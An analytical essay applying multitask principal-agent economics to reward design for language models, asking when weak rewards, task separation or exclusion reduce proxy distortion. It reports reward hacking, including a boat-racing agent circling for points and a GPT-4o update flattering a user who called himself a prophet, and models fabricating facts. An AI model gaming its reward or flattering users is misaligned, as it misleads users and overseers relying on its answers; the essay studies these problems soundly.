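# Weak incentives, separated tasks and restricted activities as remedies for distorting proxies

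## Proxies, incentives and the agent with several tasks

In a multitask principal–agent problem, one party (the principal) rewards another (the agent) for doing work that has several parts, but the principal has a usable measure for only some of them. Economists built the theory around employees and contractors, but engineers who train AI systems on a numerical reward face a similar problem, because the reward seldom covers everything they want.

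*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) opens with the debate over whether schools should pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected such pay to make teachers work harder and care more about how their students did. Opponents thought a fixed wage would do less harm, because teachers paid by test scores would drill the basic skills that standardized exams cover and give up what the tests missed, such as encouraging curiosity or improving students' writing and speech. A footnote cites a 1989 newspaper report that a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, had given her geography students the answers to a statewide basic-skills test to raise her own performance rating.

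The other example is a factory worker on piece rates, who earns a set amount for each item. If the firm can count items easily but cannot judge their quality, the worker has reason to make more items of lower quality. If the firm then deals with quality, by inspecting the goods or by designing a product that is hard to make badly, the damage may move to something else the measure misses, as when the worker runs the shared machines too hard or skimps on their upkeep.

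The agent need not be lazy or spiteful for this to happen. In the version of the model that Holmstrom and Milgrom use most, the agent divides a single stock of attention among all the tasks, and the personal burden of working depends only on the total. Each hour spent on one task therefore makes an hour on any other task more burdensome. A bonus for test results may lead a teacher to work longer, as the school wanted, but it also means that the teacher gives up a chance to earn the bonus with every hour of untested teaching.

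The second effect depends on the tasks competing. If drilling basic skills makes higher skills easier to teach, rewarding the tested skills also helps the untested ones, which improves the case for strong rewards. Whether two tasks compete depends on the work, so the principal has to find out.

The test score is a proxy, a measured quantity that the principal rewards in place of the outcome she wants. The true objective is that outcome, including the parts no measure captures. Distortion is the loss caused by the agent following the proxy where it differs from the true objective. Incentive strength is how much the agent's reward changes when the measure changes. In the contracts that Holmstrom and Milgrom study, the agent receives αx plus a fixed sum, where x is measured performance and α is the incentive strength. A worker who earns two dollars a shirt has an α of two dollars. Under a flat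 wage α is zero, so even a very bad proxy does no harm through the agent's pay.

### High-powered and low-powered incentives

Economists often call strong incentives high-powered and weak ones low-powered. The usage goes back to Williamson (1985), who adopted it in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* while trying to explain why one large firm cannot do everything that a collection of small firms can do, and more. He called incentives high-powered when someone keeps the revenue left after costs and can affect the amount through their own efforts. His example of low-powered incentives was the cost-plus contract, under which the buyer covers the supplier's costs and adds a margin, so the supplier gains little by economizing.

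Williamson imagined the owner of a small supplier selling the business to its main customer and staying on as manager. To preserve his incentive, the new owner lets him keep the division's net receipts, as before. Because he no longer owns the machines, he runs them hard to save on labour, leaves the maintenance to his successor, and invests his earnings elsewhere. The new owner can set rules for upkeep and check on them, but this is an expense that didn't exist when the manager owned the machines. The manager is also at risk, since the new owner controls the internal prices and accounting rules and can use them to shrink his share. Williamson concluded that firms would tend to use salaries with periodic review instead. He saw a drawback, because markets have stronger incentives and so hold down production costs better, and he observed that buyers accept cost-plus contracts only reluctantly.

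His observation that employees work under weaker incentives than independent contractors was part of the puzzle Holmstrom and Milgrom set out to solve. The standard theory of the time explained weak incentives by risk. Measured performance depends partly on luck, and a cautious agent dislikes pay that varies with luck, so the principal must either weaken the incentive or pay the agent extra to bear the risk. By that theory, incentives should be strong where performance can be measured well. Yet employers very often pay fixed wages, including in jobs where decent measures exist.

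McDonald's and Burger King own about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchise the rest (Holmstrom and Milgrom's figure, from 1991). A franchisee pays a royalty of at most 10 percent of sales and keeps the rest, which amounts to a commission of 90 percent or more. The manager of a company-owned restaurant does nearly the same job but typically gets no explicit reward for sales or profit. Both kinds of restaurant record sales in the same way, so inaccurate sales figures cannot explain the difference.

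Holmstrom and Milgrom propose that the harder some tasks are to measure, the less the principal should reward the ones she can measure, provided the tasks compete for the agent's attention. In the restaurant, the long-run value of the business is hard to measure. The franchisee owns that value and will look after it even with a strong sales incentive, but the same incentive would pull the hired manager's attention away from it because he does not own it. They prove that in some cases the best incentive strength is exactly zero, even for an agent who does not mind risk.

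It is harder to say how far the evidence supports them. The restaurant pattern was already known, and the model was built to fit it, so the fit provides only modest support. Anderson and Schmittlein's studies of the electronics industry, which Holmstrom and Milgrom cite, provide more direct evidence. Firms sold through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others, and the best predictor of in-house selling was how hard managers found it to measure an individual's sales. Most of the rival explanations the studies considered, such as the need for specialized training, added nothing significant.

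### Training a language model on a reward

A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, begins with pretraining. Engineers adjust its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) across a vast body of text, most of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a text but is not much good at answering a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) compares how two models continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The pretrained version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B supplied George W. Bush, then went on to mention a governor, a senator, an executive order and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave the name and the dates of his two terms and stopped.

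The further training usually starts with examples of questions and good answers, which the model learns to imitate. Engineers then train it with a reward, which has two main sources. One is a reward model, a separate model that engineers train on people's preferences between pairs of answers until it can score any answer. The other is an automatic check, which works where an answer is plainly right or wrong. A program compares the result of a maths problem with the known solution, or runs code to see whether it works.

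In reinforcement learning, the model produces a batch of answers to a prompt, the reward model or the checking program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the kind of output that scored well more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. For DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in January 2025, this stage took about 147,000 hours of processor time, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning's share of processor time has grown a good deal since.

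A reward model's score is a proxy for the judgements of hired raters, which are themselves a proxy for what users will want later. Training can raise the score without improving the answers. This is usually called reward hacking, which means raising a proxy in ways that do not serve the true objective, or that harm it. In a well-known early case, OpenAI trained a system to play a boat-racing video game and rewarded it with the game's points. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) recount in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that the system learned to spin in circles around targets that earned points, and never finished the race.

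In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's chat models, made it flatter users to an extreme degree. When a user claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet", it replied that this was "incredibly powerful" and encouraged the idea. Lambert treats the episode as a case of over-optimization, in which pressure on a proxy first improves the true objective and then makes it worse. He notes that raters' preferences can reinforce such behaviour when they give too much weight to a supportive or confident tone and too little to accuracy, but he describes this as a general mechanism and does not trace the update to it. The case still closely resembles that of the teacher, because a rater can see at a glance that an answer is friendly but has to work to find out whether it is true.

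In a 2022 experiment that Lambert also describes, Bai and colleagues showed a proxy becoming less reliable during training. They split a set of human preferences in half, built one reward model from each half, and trained a language model against only one of the two. By about 150,000 training samples, further gains on that reward model were no longer matched by gains on the other. The comparison probably understates the problem, because both reward models learned from the same pool of raters, and any mistake the raters shared would have raised both scores.

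### Better measures and the three remedies

The obvious response is to improve the measure, and this is often worth doing. The school could add an essay to the test, and the developer could hire more careful raters. Automatic checks have also helped. Lambert notes that developers of reasoning models found rewards based on such checks less prone to over-optimization. But a check can miss qualities that matter. For example, a program that confirms the answer to a maths problem does not test whether a student could follow the explanation.

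Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that a gap will nearly always remain. They compare the reward to a contract. An agreement to deliver a hundred pounds of peas on Tuesday for 200 dollars looks complete until a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Lawyers and economists gave up long ago on contracts that cover every contingency, and the reasons carry over to rewards. Designers fail to foresee some situations, decide that others are not worth the effort of specifying, and cannot yet express some of what they want in a form that a learning algorithm can use. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Their argument is an analogy and gives no estimate of how large the gap will be in a given system, but the example of the factory worker's machines suggests that even a small gap may matter.

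*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) supports this with a mathematical result. In its model, resources are limited and the principal cares about L features of the world, but the reward includes only J < L of them. The paper gives the exact conditions under which optimizing such a reward indefinitely makes the principal's overall utility arbitrarily low. Under those conditions, adding features to the reward does not prevent this as long as any are missing. The principal does better if the reward can refer to the full state of the world, or if she keeps revising it. Better measurement therefore helps in this model when it continues after training has started. The result also depends heavily on the optimization being indefinite, and how strongly to optimize a measure is a separate decision from what to measure.

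Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedies take the flawed measure as given.

- Weak incentives: the principal rewards the measure only a little, or pays a flat wage, so that the agent has less reason to desert the unmeasured tasks.
- Task separation: the principal gives the tasks that are easy to measure to one agent and the rest to another, so that a strong reward for the former draws no effort from the latter.
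- Exclusion: the principal forbids some activities outright, as an employer may forbid salaried staff to do private business on company time.

All three remedies come from one theory of human workers, and it is not obvious which of them also work for trained models. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield identify the main difference. A person arrives at work with their own wants, whereas an AI system gets its goal from its designer, so in principle their interests do not conflict. They add that this holds only as long as the stated reward matches what the designer wants. Training on a reward that does not match creates the same kind of conflict that employers have with workers.

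Even so, a remedy that works in a firm may fail for an AI system with the same conflict. A teacher on a flat wage still teaches, because most people will do a fair amount of work without a bonus, but a model that receives the same reward whatever it does learns nothing from it. A worker also has limited attention each day, and it is much less clear what the corresponding limit is for a model. Each remedy worked in the firm for a particular reason, so applying it to AI systems requires establishing whether that reason has a counterpart in how developers train and deploy them.

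## How strongly to reward a flawed measure

A principal who has only a flawed measure must still decide how much to pay the agent for performing well on it. Two models from the economics of incentives can guide that choice. In one, the measure puts the wrong weights on the agent's tasks. In the other, it leaves a task out, and the tasks may compete for the agent's effort. A weak reward can be best in either model, but for different reasons, and a principal who confuses those reasons may weaken a reward that was doing no harm.

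### A measure with the wrong weights

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk.

The agent puts effort a₁ into task 1 and a₂ into task 2. A unit of effort on task 1 is worth f₁ to the principal and raises the measure by g₁; for task 2, these values are f₂ and g₂. The principal therefore gains f₁a₁ + f₂a₂, written f·a, while the measure rises by g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, written g·a. The agent's disutility from effort is ½(a₁² + a₂²), so each further unit of effort on a task is more burdensome than the last, but work on one task does not make the other harder.

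The principal pays b for each unit of the measure, so b is the incentive strength. The agent adds effort to task 1 until the pay for one more unit, bg₁, equals its extra cost, a₁, and does the same for task 2. He ends up at a = bg. The surplus is the value he produces minus his cost of effort, and the two parties can divide it however they like through the fixed part of his pay. It comes to

b(f·g) − ½b²|g|²,

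where |g|² is g₁² + g₂². The gain grows in proportion to b and the cost grows with its square, so the surplus rises at first, reaches a peak and then falls. The peak is at

b* = f·g / |g|².

Suppose f = (2, 1) and g = (1, 3). Task 1 is worth twice as much as task 2, but the measure responds three times as strongly to task 2. At b = 1, the agent puts in efforts of 1 and 3. The principal gains 5, the agent's effort costs 5, and the surplus is zero. At b = 0.5, his efforts are 0.5 and 1.5, which are worth 2.5 and cost 1.25. The surplus is 1.25, the highest any rate can achieve. If the principal could dictate the efforts, she would choose 2 and 1 and get a surplus of 2.5, which economists call the first best.

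Changing b cannot recover the missing half of the surplus. A higher rate makes the agent work more, but he still gives task 2 three times as much effort as task 1. If we draw f and g as arrows from the same point, the agent's efforts must lie along g, and the principal does best by setting b so that they reach the point on that line nearest to the tip of f. The surplus there is cos²θ of the first best, where θ is the angle between the arrows. In the example θ is 45 degrees, so cos²θ is one half. The principal needs a different measure to change how the agent divides his effort between the tasks.

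Setting b slightly too high or too low loses fairly little surplus. A rate of half or one and a half times the best one still yields three quarters of the surplus that the measure allows. At twice the best rate the surplus is gone, and beyond that the principal and agent together would do better without the reward.

An unpaid agent does no work in this model, so even a badly distorted measure deserves some reward as long as θ is less than 90 degrees. A measure that leaves something out does not necessarily deserve a weak reward. If f is still (2, 1) and the measure is g = (2, 0), which values task 1 correctly and ignores task 2, the best rate b is 1, the full value of the output. The principal gets 2 of the possible 2.5 and loses the rest because nothing induces the agent to do task 2. Lowering b would not change that, and the agent would do less of task 1.

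A measure that is right on average can also distort effort. Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1993), in *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, use a model that Baker worked out in 1992, in which the worker has a single task but learns each day how much his effort will move the measure. This responsiveness, μ, varies from day to day and averages 1. He puts in more effort on days when μ is high, so the best rate is 1/(1 + the variance of μ). With a variance of 1, the principal should pay half the value of the output, even though the measure is unbiased. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that this is another form of the multitask problem, since effort on each kind of day can count as a separate task.

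Risk, Baker's other number, lowers the rate further. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, gives the best rate for a measure that also varies with luck as f·g / (|g|² + rσ²), where σ² is the variance of the luck and r is the agent's aversion to risk. In the example with f = (2, 1) and g = (1, 3), setting rσ² to 10 halves the best rate to 0.25 and the surplus to 0.625.

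Manipulation can replace luck in this calculation, as Holmstrom and Milgrom remark in a footnote. Suppose the agent has a third task, falsifying records, which takes effort and raises the measure but is worth nothing to the principal (f₃ = 0). If g₃² is 10, the best rate is again 0.25 and the surplus 0.625, even for an agent who doesn't mind risk. The easier the measure is to inflate, the larger g₃ is and the lower the rate the principal should pay.

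### A task the measure leaves out

Baker's cost function keeps the tasks apart. Holmstrom and Milgrom's linear model lets them interact, and this changes the advice about omitted tasks.

The agent again receives a fixed sum plus α for each unit of the measure. The two had argued in an earlier paper that such a straight-line scheme is the best one for an agent who works continuously and can watch his results accumulate. In their teacher example, test scores reflect her effort on basic skills but not on higher skills. B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on each. C₁₁ and C₂₂ describe how fast each kind of teaching becomes more burdensome as she does more of it. C₁₂ describes how much a little more of one kind adds to the burden of doing more of the other. It is positive when the two kinds compete for her effort and negative when doing one makes the other easier.

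The best rate for test scores, which is equation (7) in their paper, is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

The numerator is the value of the extra tested teaching minus the value of the untested teaching that it displaces. Nobody pays the teacher for higher skills, so she teaches them up to the point where any more would become a burden. When the bonus draws another unit of effort into basic skills, the burden of teaching higher skills rises by C₁₂, and she cuts back on them by C₁₂/C₂₂ units until the burden is gone. The school loses B₂ for each unit she drops. The denominator is the allowance for risk and equals 1 if the scores contain no luck or the teacher doesn't mind the risk.

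If B₁ = C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1 and luck does not affect the scores, the best rate depends on the other two numbers as follows.

| Interaction between the tasks (C₁₂) | Value of the untested task (B₂) | Best rate for the tested task (α) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | any | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

In the top row, the school should pay the full value of the tested task, however valuable the untested one is. Leaving a task out of the test justifies a weaker reward only when the two tasks compete. If they help each other, the school should pay more than the tested task is worth by itself, because the bonus is then its only way to encourage the untested one.

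If the untested task is worth more than 2 in the rows where the tasks compete, the formula gives a negative rate, which means fining teachers for good scores. A teacher could usually avoid the fine by letting scores drop, which takes no effort. The best practical rate is then zero, and Holmstrom and Milgrom stress that this can be true even if the tests measure basic skills perfectly.

The formula applies only if the teacher does some of both kinds of teaching. A teacher who would never teach higher skills without being paid for them has nothing to cut back, so the school loses nothing by giving her a strong bonus. The case for weak incentives therefore depends on people doing some work unpaid, which hardly matters in models with a single task.

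Interaction between tasks also makes Baker's angle unreliable. Budde compares two measures of a job in which only task 1 has any value. One measure tracks task 1 exactly, and the other counts both tasks equally. The second should lose half the first-best surplus according to the angle, but it loses only a quarter in his example, because each task makes the other easier and some work on task 2 is therefore worth doing. The principal even does better with this distorted measure once r exceeds 2, although it has twice the variance of the exact one, because it responds to more of what the agent does and so gives a stronger signal relative to the noise. Budde concludes that the principal should compare the efforts a measure produces with the efforts she wants, and that the measure's resemblance to her objective matters only so far as it helps produce those efforts.

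### When the best bonus is zero

Contracts for home remodelling seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be miserable for the homeowner. Contracts for commercial buildings often do. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that commercial work is more standardized, so the buyer can specify and check its quality, whereas a homeowner relies on courtesy, care over details and good advice, none of which she can measure. They admit that the reason may instead be that homeowners keep changing the design, and each change would upset the deadline.

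Their Proposition 1 states conditions under which the homeowner should pay a flat wage. The contractor spends t₁ hours on the unmeasured qualities and t₂ hours on speed, and he earns α for each unit of measured speed. His personal cost depends only on the total, t₁ + t₂, and is lowest at some positive total, t̄, because he likes to be busy up to a point. The job's value to the homeowner, B(t₁, t₂), rises with either kind of effort but is zero if t₁ is zero. The proof compares the cases where α is positive, zero and negative.

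1. With α = 0, the contractor works t̄ hours, since that total suits him best, and he does not care how he divides them. The homeowner tells him the division she prefers. She gets a job of positive value, the contractor bears no risk, and his personal cost is as low as it can be.
2. With α > 0, an hour spent on speed earns money and an hour spent on care does not, though both are equally tiring. He spends every hour on speed. Because t₁ is zero, the job is worth nothing, and his personal cost is no lower than under the flat wage.
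3. With α < 0, he spends no time on speed and at most t̄ hours on care. Under a flat wage the homeowner could have asked him to spend all t̄ hours on care, so she cannot have gained, and he may now bear risk as well.

The flat wage is therefore the best linear contract. The argument holds for a positive bonus of any size. If the contractor would happily work forty hours and the homeowner wants fifteen of them spent on care, a one-dollar bonus moves all fifteen away from care, just as a thousand-dollar bonus would. A principal who pays a small bonus as a compromise gets the full distortion and very little extra work. Bond and Gomes (2009), in *Multitask principal-agent problems*, study a different class of models and also find that the best schemes are generally "fragile", meaning that small changes in the underlying conditions can upset them.

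The result depends on several conditions that most jobs meet only in part. The unmeasured work must be essential, or at least very valuable. Holmstrom and Milgrom's companion result for employees requires instead that what the agent achieves on both tasks without a bonus be worth more than the most the principal could get from either task alone. Suppose the agent likes to work 2 units in total, other totals t cost him ½(t − 2)², and effort t₁ on the measured task is worth 4√t₁. If effort on the unmeasured task is just as valuable, a flat wage with an even split yields 8, while a bonus that sends all his effort to the measured task yields at most about 6.4 after subtracting his effort cost. If effort t₂ on the unmeasured task is worth only √t₂, the flat wage yields about 5.8, and the principal should pay the bonus and accept that the unmeasured task won't be done.

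The agent must also be able to move his attention freely from one task to the other. If too much of one kind of work becomes tedious, a small bonus moves only some of his effort, and equation (7) usually gives a low but nonzero rate.

He must also do a reasonable amount of work, t̄, without extra pay. If t̄ were zero, the homeowner would get nothing for the flat wage, and avoiding the distortion would not have helped her.

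The agent must also follow the principal's instructions when the choice makes no difference to him. A contractor on a flat wage who loves talking to clients and hates sweeping up will talk too much and sweep too little, and the homeowner cannot correct this with pay. But a principal can sometimes benefit from an agent's preferences by choosing the right agent. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, show that if a company can measure financial returns better than its effect on society, it may be better off appointing a manager who cares more about the social effect than investors do. The manager's preference then counteracts the incentive to favor financial returns because they are better measured.

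The argument for weak incentives does not depend on the contractor being averse to risk. A positive bonus hurts the homeowner because the contractor neglects the work she cannot measure, and he does so whether or not he minds uncertain pay. Economists would normally recommend selling the whole enterprise to an agent who is indifferent to risk, so that he bears every consequence of his choices. But that requires transferring the full value of the work to him, including the unmeasured part, and a contractor cannot own the homeowner's pleasure in a well-finished kitchen.

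The multitask explanation has the advantage of not depending on risk, as the older explanation of weak incentives does. If risk were the main reason for weak incentives, incentive pay should be weaker in more uncertain environments, but *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) finds little support for that prediction in the empirical research. This finding removes one reason to think the multitask explanation is unnecessary, though it doesn't confirm that explanation.

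### Objections to weakening the reward

The most direct objection is that the tasks may help each other, in which case equation (7) itself implies that the reward should be stronger. But tasks that help each other at moderate levels may start to compete when the reward pushes one of them far enough. For example, some arithmetic practice helps a class with word problems, but a term of only arithmetic leaves no time for them. Evidence that two tasks help each other under a mild bonus is therefore weak evidence that they would do so under a much stronger one.

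#### Judgement and repeated dealings

Another objection is that the principal can often observe qualities that she cannot measure. A supervisor may know who does careful work even though she could not prove it in court. Lincoln Electric, an American maker of welding equipment, was famous for its piece rates, but Baker and colleagues report that in a typical year half of a worker's pay came from a bonus based on managers' judgments of qualities such as cooperation, innovation and dependability. They contrast it with firms that relied on a formula, such as Sears, which paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops according to the profits on repairs that customers authorized. Mechanics misled customers into paying for unnecessary work, California officials prepared to close Sears's repair business across the state, and the company abolished the scheme in 1992.

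A bonus based on judgement also has a weakness, because the firm can receive good work and then claim it was poor to avoid paying. In Baker and colleagues' model, only the firm's concern for its reputation prevents this. A firm that cheats saves the bonus today, but workers will not believe its promises again. They will still accept a contract based on the objective measure if it is attractive enough, so the firm loses the difference between the profits it makes when workers trust it and those it could make using the objective measure alone. It keeps its promise only if the present value of that difference exceeds the bonus.

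As the objective measure improves, so does the contract that the firm can fall back on, and the firm has less to lose by breaking a promise to pay a bonus based on its judgement. In Baker and colleagues' numerical example, with a discount rate of 8 percent, the firm cannot credibly promise any such bonus until the variance of μ passes 12/13. At that level of distortion, the best objective bonus rate has already fallen to about half. An employer who refines a formula may therefore destroy an arrangement based on trust that worked better than the refined formula will.

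Improving the objective measure can instead let the firm credibly promise more. If the measure is so poor that the firm would have to close without its workers' trust, improving it makes the relationship more valuable without giving the firm a better alternative. Baker and colleagues support these predictions with case studies, which they present as consistent with the models, not as tests of them.

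Judgement is therefore less of an objection to weak incentives than it seems. If the bonus that the principal can credibly base on judgement covers a share s of the agent's full contribution, the best rate on the objective measure is (1 − s) times what it would otherwise have been. Good judgement lets the principal reward the flawed measure less without losing the agent's effort, but it does not make it safe to reward that measure strongly. The model also treats the supervisor's assessment as accurate, or at worst imprecise. It leaves for later work favouritism and other bias, which would make the assessment another distorted measure.

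#### Keeping the criteria hidden

The remaining alternative is to keep the reward strong and hide the criteria. Jeremy Bentham recommended this for civil service examinations in 1830, reasoning that candidates would have to learn the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part would be tested. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, quote him alongside more recent proposals for hospitals and law schools. *U.S. News* ranked American law schools by a published formula, and some schools enrolled fewer full-time students to raise the median test score, or created jobs for their graduates to improve the employment figures. The magazine later signalled that it would disclose less about its method.

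In Ederer and colleagues' model, an agent works on two tasks and finds one easier, but the principal, who wants a balance of both, doesn't know which. If she announces how much weight each task carries in the agent's pay, no set of linear contracts will get both kinds of agent to work on both tasks, even if agents can choose from a menu. She can instead write two pay schedules, one favouring each task, and announce that she will pick between them at random once the work is done. An agent who puts all his effort into task 1 will be paid very well under one schedule and badly under the other, so if he dislikes risk, he spreads his effort across both tasks as insurance.

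Hiding the criteria adds uncertainty, and the principal has to compensate the agent for it. Ederer and colleagues prove that some published contract does better than hidden criteria if the agent has no private knowledge of which task he finds easier, if he is not risk-averse enough, or if the principal does not value balance between the tasks enough. Hidden criteria have the clearest advantage when the agent only slightly prefers one task to the other, or when he is very risk-averse and the measures contain little noise.

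Hiding the weights is therefore a narrower remedy than Bentham's argument suggests. An agent who doesn't mind risk responds only to the average of the two schedules, so the uncertainty does not balance his work. Both tasks must also have a measure. Bentham's examiners could set a question on any part of the syllabus, but a homeowner who cannot score courtesy gains nothing by hiding the weights on courtesy and speed. For courtesy, she still has to rely on weak rewards, judgement, task separation or exclusion.

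### What to ask before weakening a reward

The models require numbers that a designer will rarely have, but most of their recommendations depend on facts she can find out at least roughly.

- What does the agent do when the measure earns nothing? If the answer is very little, a flat wage will produce very little, and the choice is between a weak reward and a strong one.
- Does more effort on the measured task take effort away from the rest? She can raise the rate for a few agents, then examine a small sample of their unmeasured work far more closely than she could afford to examine all of it. If that work has not suffered, the omission gives her no reason to weaken the reward. If it has, the comparison in the numerator of equation (7) is between what she gained and what she lost.
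- Does the measure overpay for something, or can the agent inflate it directly? Either is a reason for a lower rate even if the tasks do not compete at all, and she should look for a better measure at the same time, since a change in the rate cannot correct the direction of the agent's effort.
- How freely can the agent switch? If he can move all his attention at no cost to himself, halving the bonus may achieve nothing, and she should compare the results of a full-strength bonus with those of no bonus. The trial should include a rate of zero for this reason.
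- How bad would it be if the unmeasured work stopped? For a contractor's care over the wiring the answer may settle the matter. For his conversation it may be a price worth paying for an earlier finish.
- Can someone judge the unmeasured work fairly, and does the agent have reason to believe that the judgement will count? If so, she can lower the rate on the measure and put the money into the bonus that depends on judgement, up to the amount that the agent trusts her to pay.

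## Which parts of the theory apply to a trained model

An employer can weaken an incentive by halving a bonus, and the employee will usually respond. But halving every score from a reward model may leave the trained model exactly the same. The following questions can help a designer tell whether an AI technique is a real counterpart of a weak incentive or only a loose analogy.

- What weakens the reward's pull? An employee finds effort burdensome, so a smaller bonus gets less of it.
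- What does the agent do when the pull is zero? A contractor on a flat wage still works a reasonable number of hours.
- Why does weakening help? In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, it helps because the contractor's attention returns to the work that the homeowner cannot measure.

Stopping training early, for example, weakens the reward's effect on any system. But if the system began with random parameters, the result is only a less competent system, so the technique fails on the second question. Task separation and exclusion leave the reward at full strength, so only the last question matters for them. In their case, that question is whether the reason they work in a firm also holds for a model.

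### What the reward pulls against

Multiplying a reward by a positive constant never changes which policy gets the most reward, so an agent that only maximizes reward would behave the same way if every reward were a thousand times smaller. For example, if a model can give one of three answers, which score 2, 5 and 9, the third is still the best after the developer halves the scores to 1, 2.5 and 4.5.

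An employee chooses his effort to maximize his bonus, αx, minus the burden of the work. This is the same as maximizing x minus the burden divided by α, so halving α changes his effort as much as doubling the burden would. The size of α affects his choice only because the burden does not shrink along with it.

For a language model, the usual competing term is the KL penalty, which grows as the model moves away from its starting behaviour and is scaled by a coefficient β. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) calls 1/β the reward strength. In the paper's example, a model initially answers a political question in a left-leaning way 90 percent of the time and neutrally 10 percent of the time. The user values the left-leaning answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. If the developer uses these values as rewards and sets the strength to 1, the neutral answer's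 share rises only to 23 percent, and the average value to the user is 1.23. With rewards of 0 and 3, the share rises to 69 percent and the average value to 1.69. Only the gap between the two rewards matters here, so tripling it has the same effect as dividing β by three. Without a penalty, a model that purely maximized reward would give the neutral answer every time under either pair of rewards.

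A limit on training can replace the penalty. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, each adjustment to the parameters is proportional to the reward, so a model trained on half the reward for the same number of steps will change less. But many training algorithms rescale their adjustments to a standard size, which cancels the effect of halving the reward. With those algorithms, the developer has to limit training by taking fewer or smaller steps.

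The competing term can also be another reward. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may need to give a self-driving car a weaker reward for speed than they could, because their measures of cooperative driving are much less reliable than their measures of speed. Designers must weaken the reward for speed relative to the reward for cooperation, since halving both would change nothing. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also suggest that designers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. Whether that is wise depends on how the system would behave without that reward.

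### What the model does without the reward

Holmstrom and Milgrom's case for a flat wage assumes that the contractor will work without incentive pay. A robot trained from scratch with no reward for moving boxes will move them only by accident, but a pretrained language model that has learned to imitate good answers will answer questions without a reward. The closest equivalent of a flat wage is therefore to skip reinforcement learning and release the pretrained model as it is.

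People bring social norms to a job as well as a willingness to work. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow an example in which a robot learns to carry boxes across an empty room and is then used in a room with a vase in its path. The reward has no term for vases, so the robot knocks it over. A human mover with the same contract would walk around it, because she might otherwise have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. Lawyers would say that her contract contains implied terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to AI alignment will also have to draw on norms from outside the reward.

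A pretrained model has learned from a vast amount of text by people who share such norms, so it may well behave as if it knew about the vase. But its good behaviour is less protected than the mover's. If the firm raises her pay per box, she still faces dismissal and shame for carelessness, whereas reinforcement learning can change the parameters that made the model careful. Unless a penalty or a limit on training restrains those changes, a strong reward can erode the behaviour that made a weak reward attractive.

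The starting behaviour may also be bad. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested two small models that had learned to answer questions by imitation and had not yet trained on a reward. The Qwen model answered 41 percent of a set of factual questions correctly, and the Llama model 35 percent. When asked about studies, laws and towns that did not exist, they made up details in 83 and 95 percent of cases, respectively. Keeping these models close to their starting behaviour would also preserve the fabrication. The left-leaning model in the earlier example has the same problem on a smaller scale, which is why a stronger reward improved it.

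Wang, Lin and colleagues also give an example where no reward would have been better than a strong one. They used a reward model to steer Qwen3-8B as it wrote its answers, without retraining it. At a reward strength of 0.5 they saw no reward hacking. At higher strengths the scores went up, but GPT-4 judged fewer than 40 percent of the answers to be at least as good as the model's unsteered ones. The comparison covered 300 prompts and relied on one judge. This kind of test is still useful because it compares the rewarded model with its own unrewarded behaviour.

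### Whether a reward is like pay

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that incentive design carries over to AI agents, meaning systems that plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. Profit shares and performance pay work because the agent is self-interested, which an AI agent arguably is not. Kolt quotes the legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey, who wrote that "robots don't necessarily care about money". A developer might be able to make an AI agent care about its own resources, but this would create the conflict of interest that incentive pay is supposed to fix.

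That a trained model may not want anything is a good objection to offering it incentives once it is finished. But training on a reward doesn't depend on the model wanting anything. The algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely, so if the scores are distorted, the behaviour will be too. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a system with such a reward "weakly strategic", and a system can fit that description without plotting against anyone.

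Kolt also argues that AI agents often fail because of incompetence, while the economists' remedies deal with motivation. His example is a customer service agent that gives a wrong account of company policy in an unfamiliar situation. Similarly, if a coding model leaves out a security check because it does not know how to do one, weakening the reward for speed will not make it add the check. The developer can look for the cause by asking for the check explicitly. If the model then does it well, the reward may be the problem, but if it cannot, it needs better training.

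The conclusions of economists' models also often depend on fine details of the setting, so a result about contractors may not hold for a different kind of agent. Most of these models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, and few consider an agent more capable than the principal. A principal could use such a model to calculate how much to pay an agent who might falsify records, but not to discover a way of falsifying them that the principal has never thought of.

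### Wang and Huang's distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, make the strongest claim that the economic theory applies to trained models. They describe training on a reward model as "a precise instance" of the multitask problem, and say they have proved that any optimized agent will put too little effort into qualities that its evaluation does not cover. They assume that outputs have several qualities, that evaluation captures only some of them, that behaviour responds to evaluation, and that resources are finite. They think no alignment researcher should deny these assumptions.

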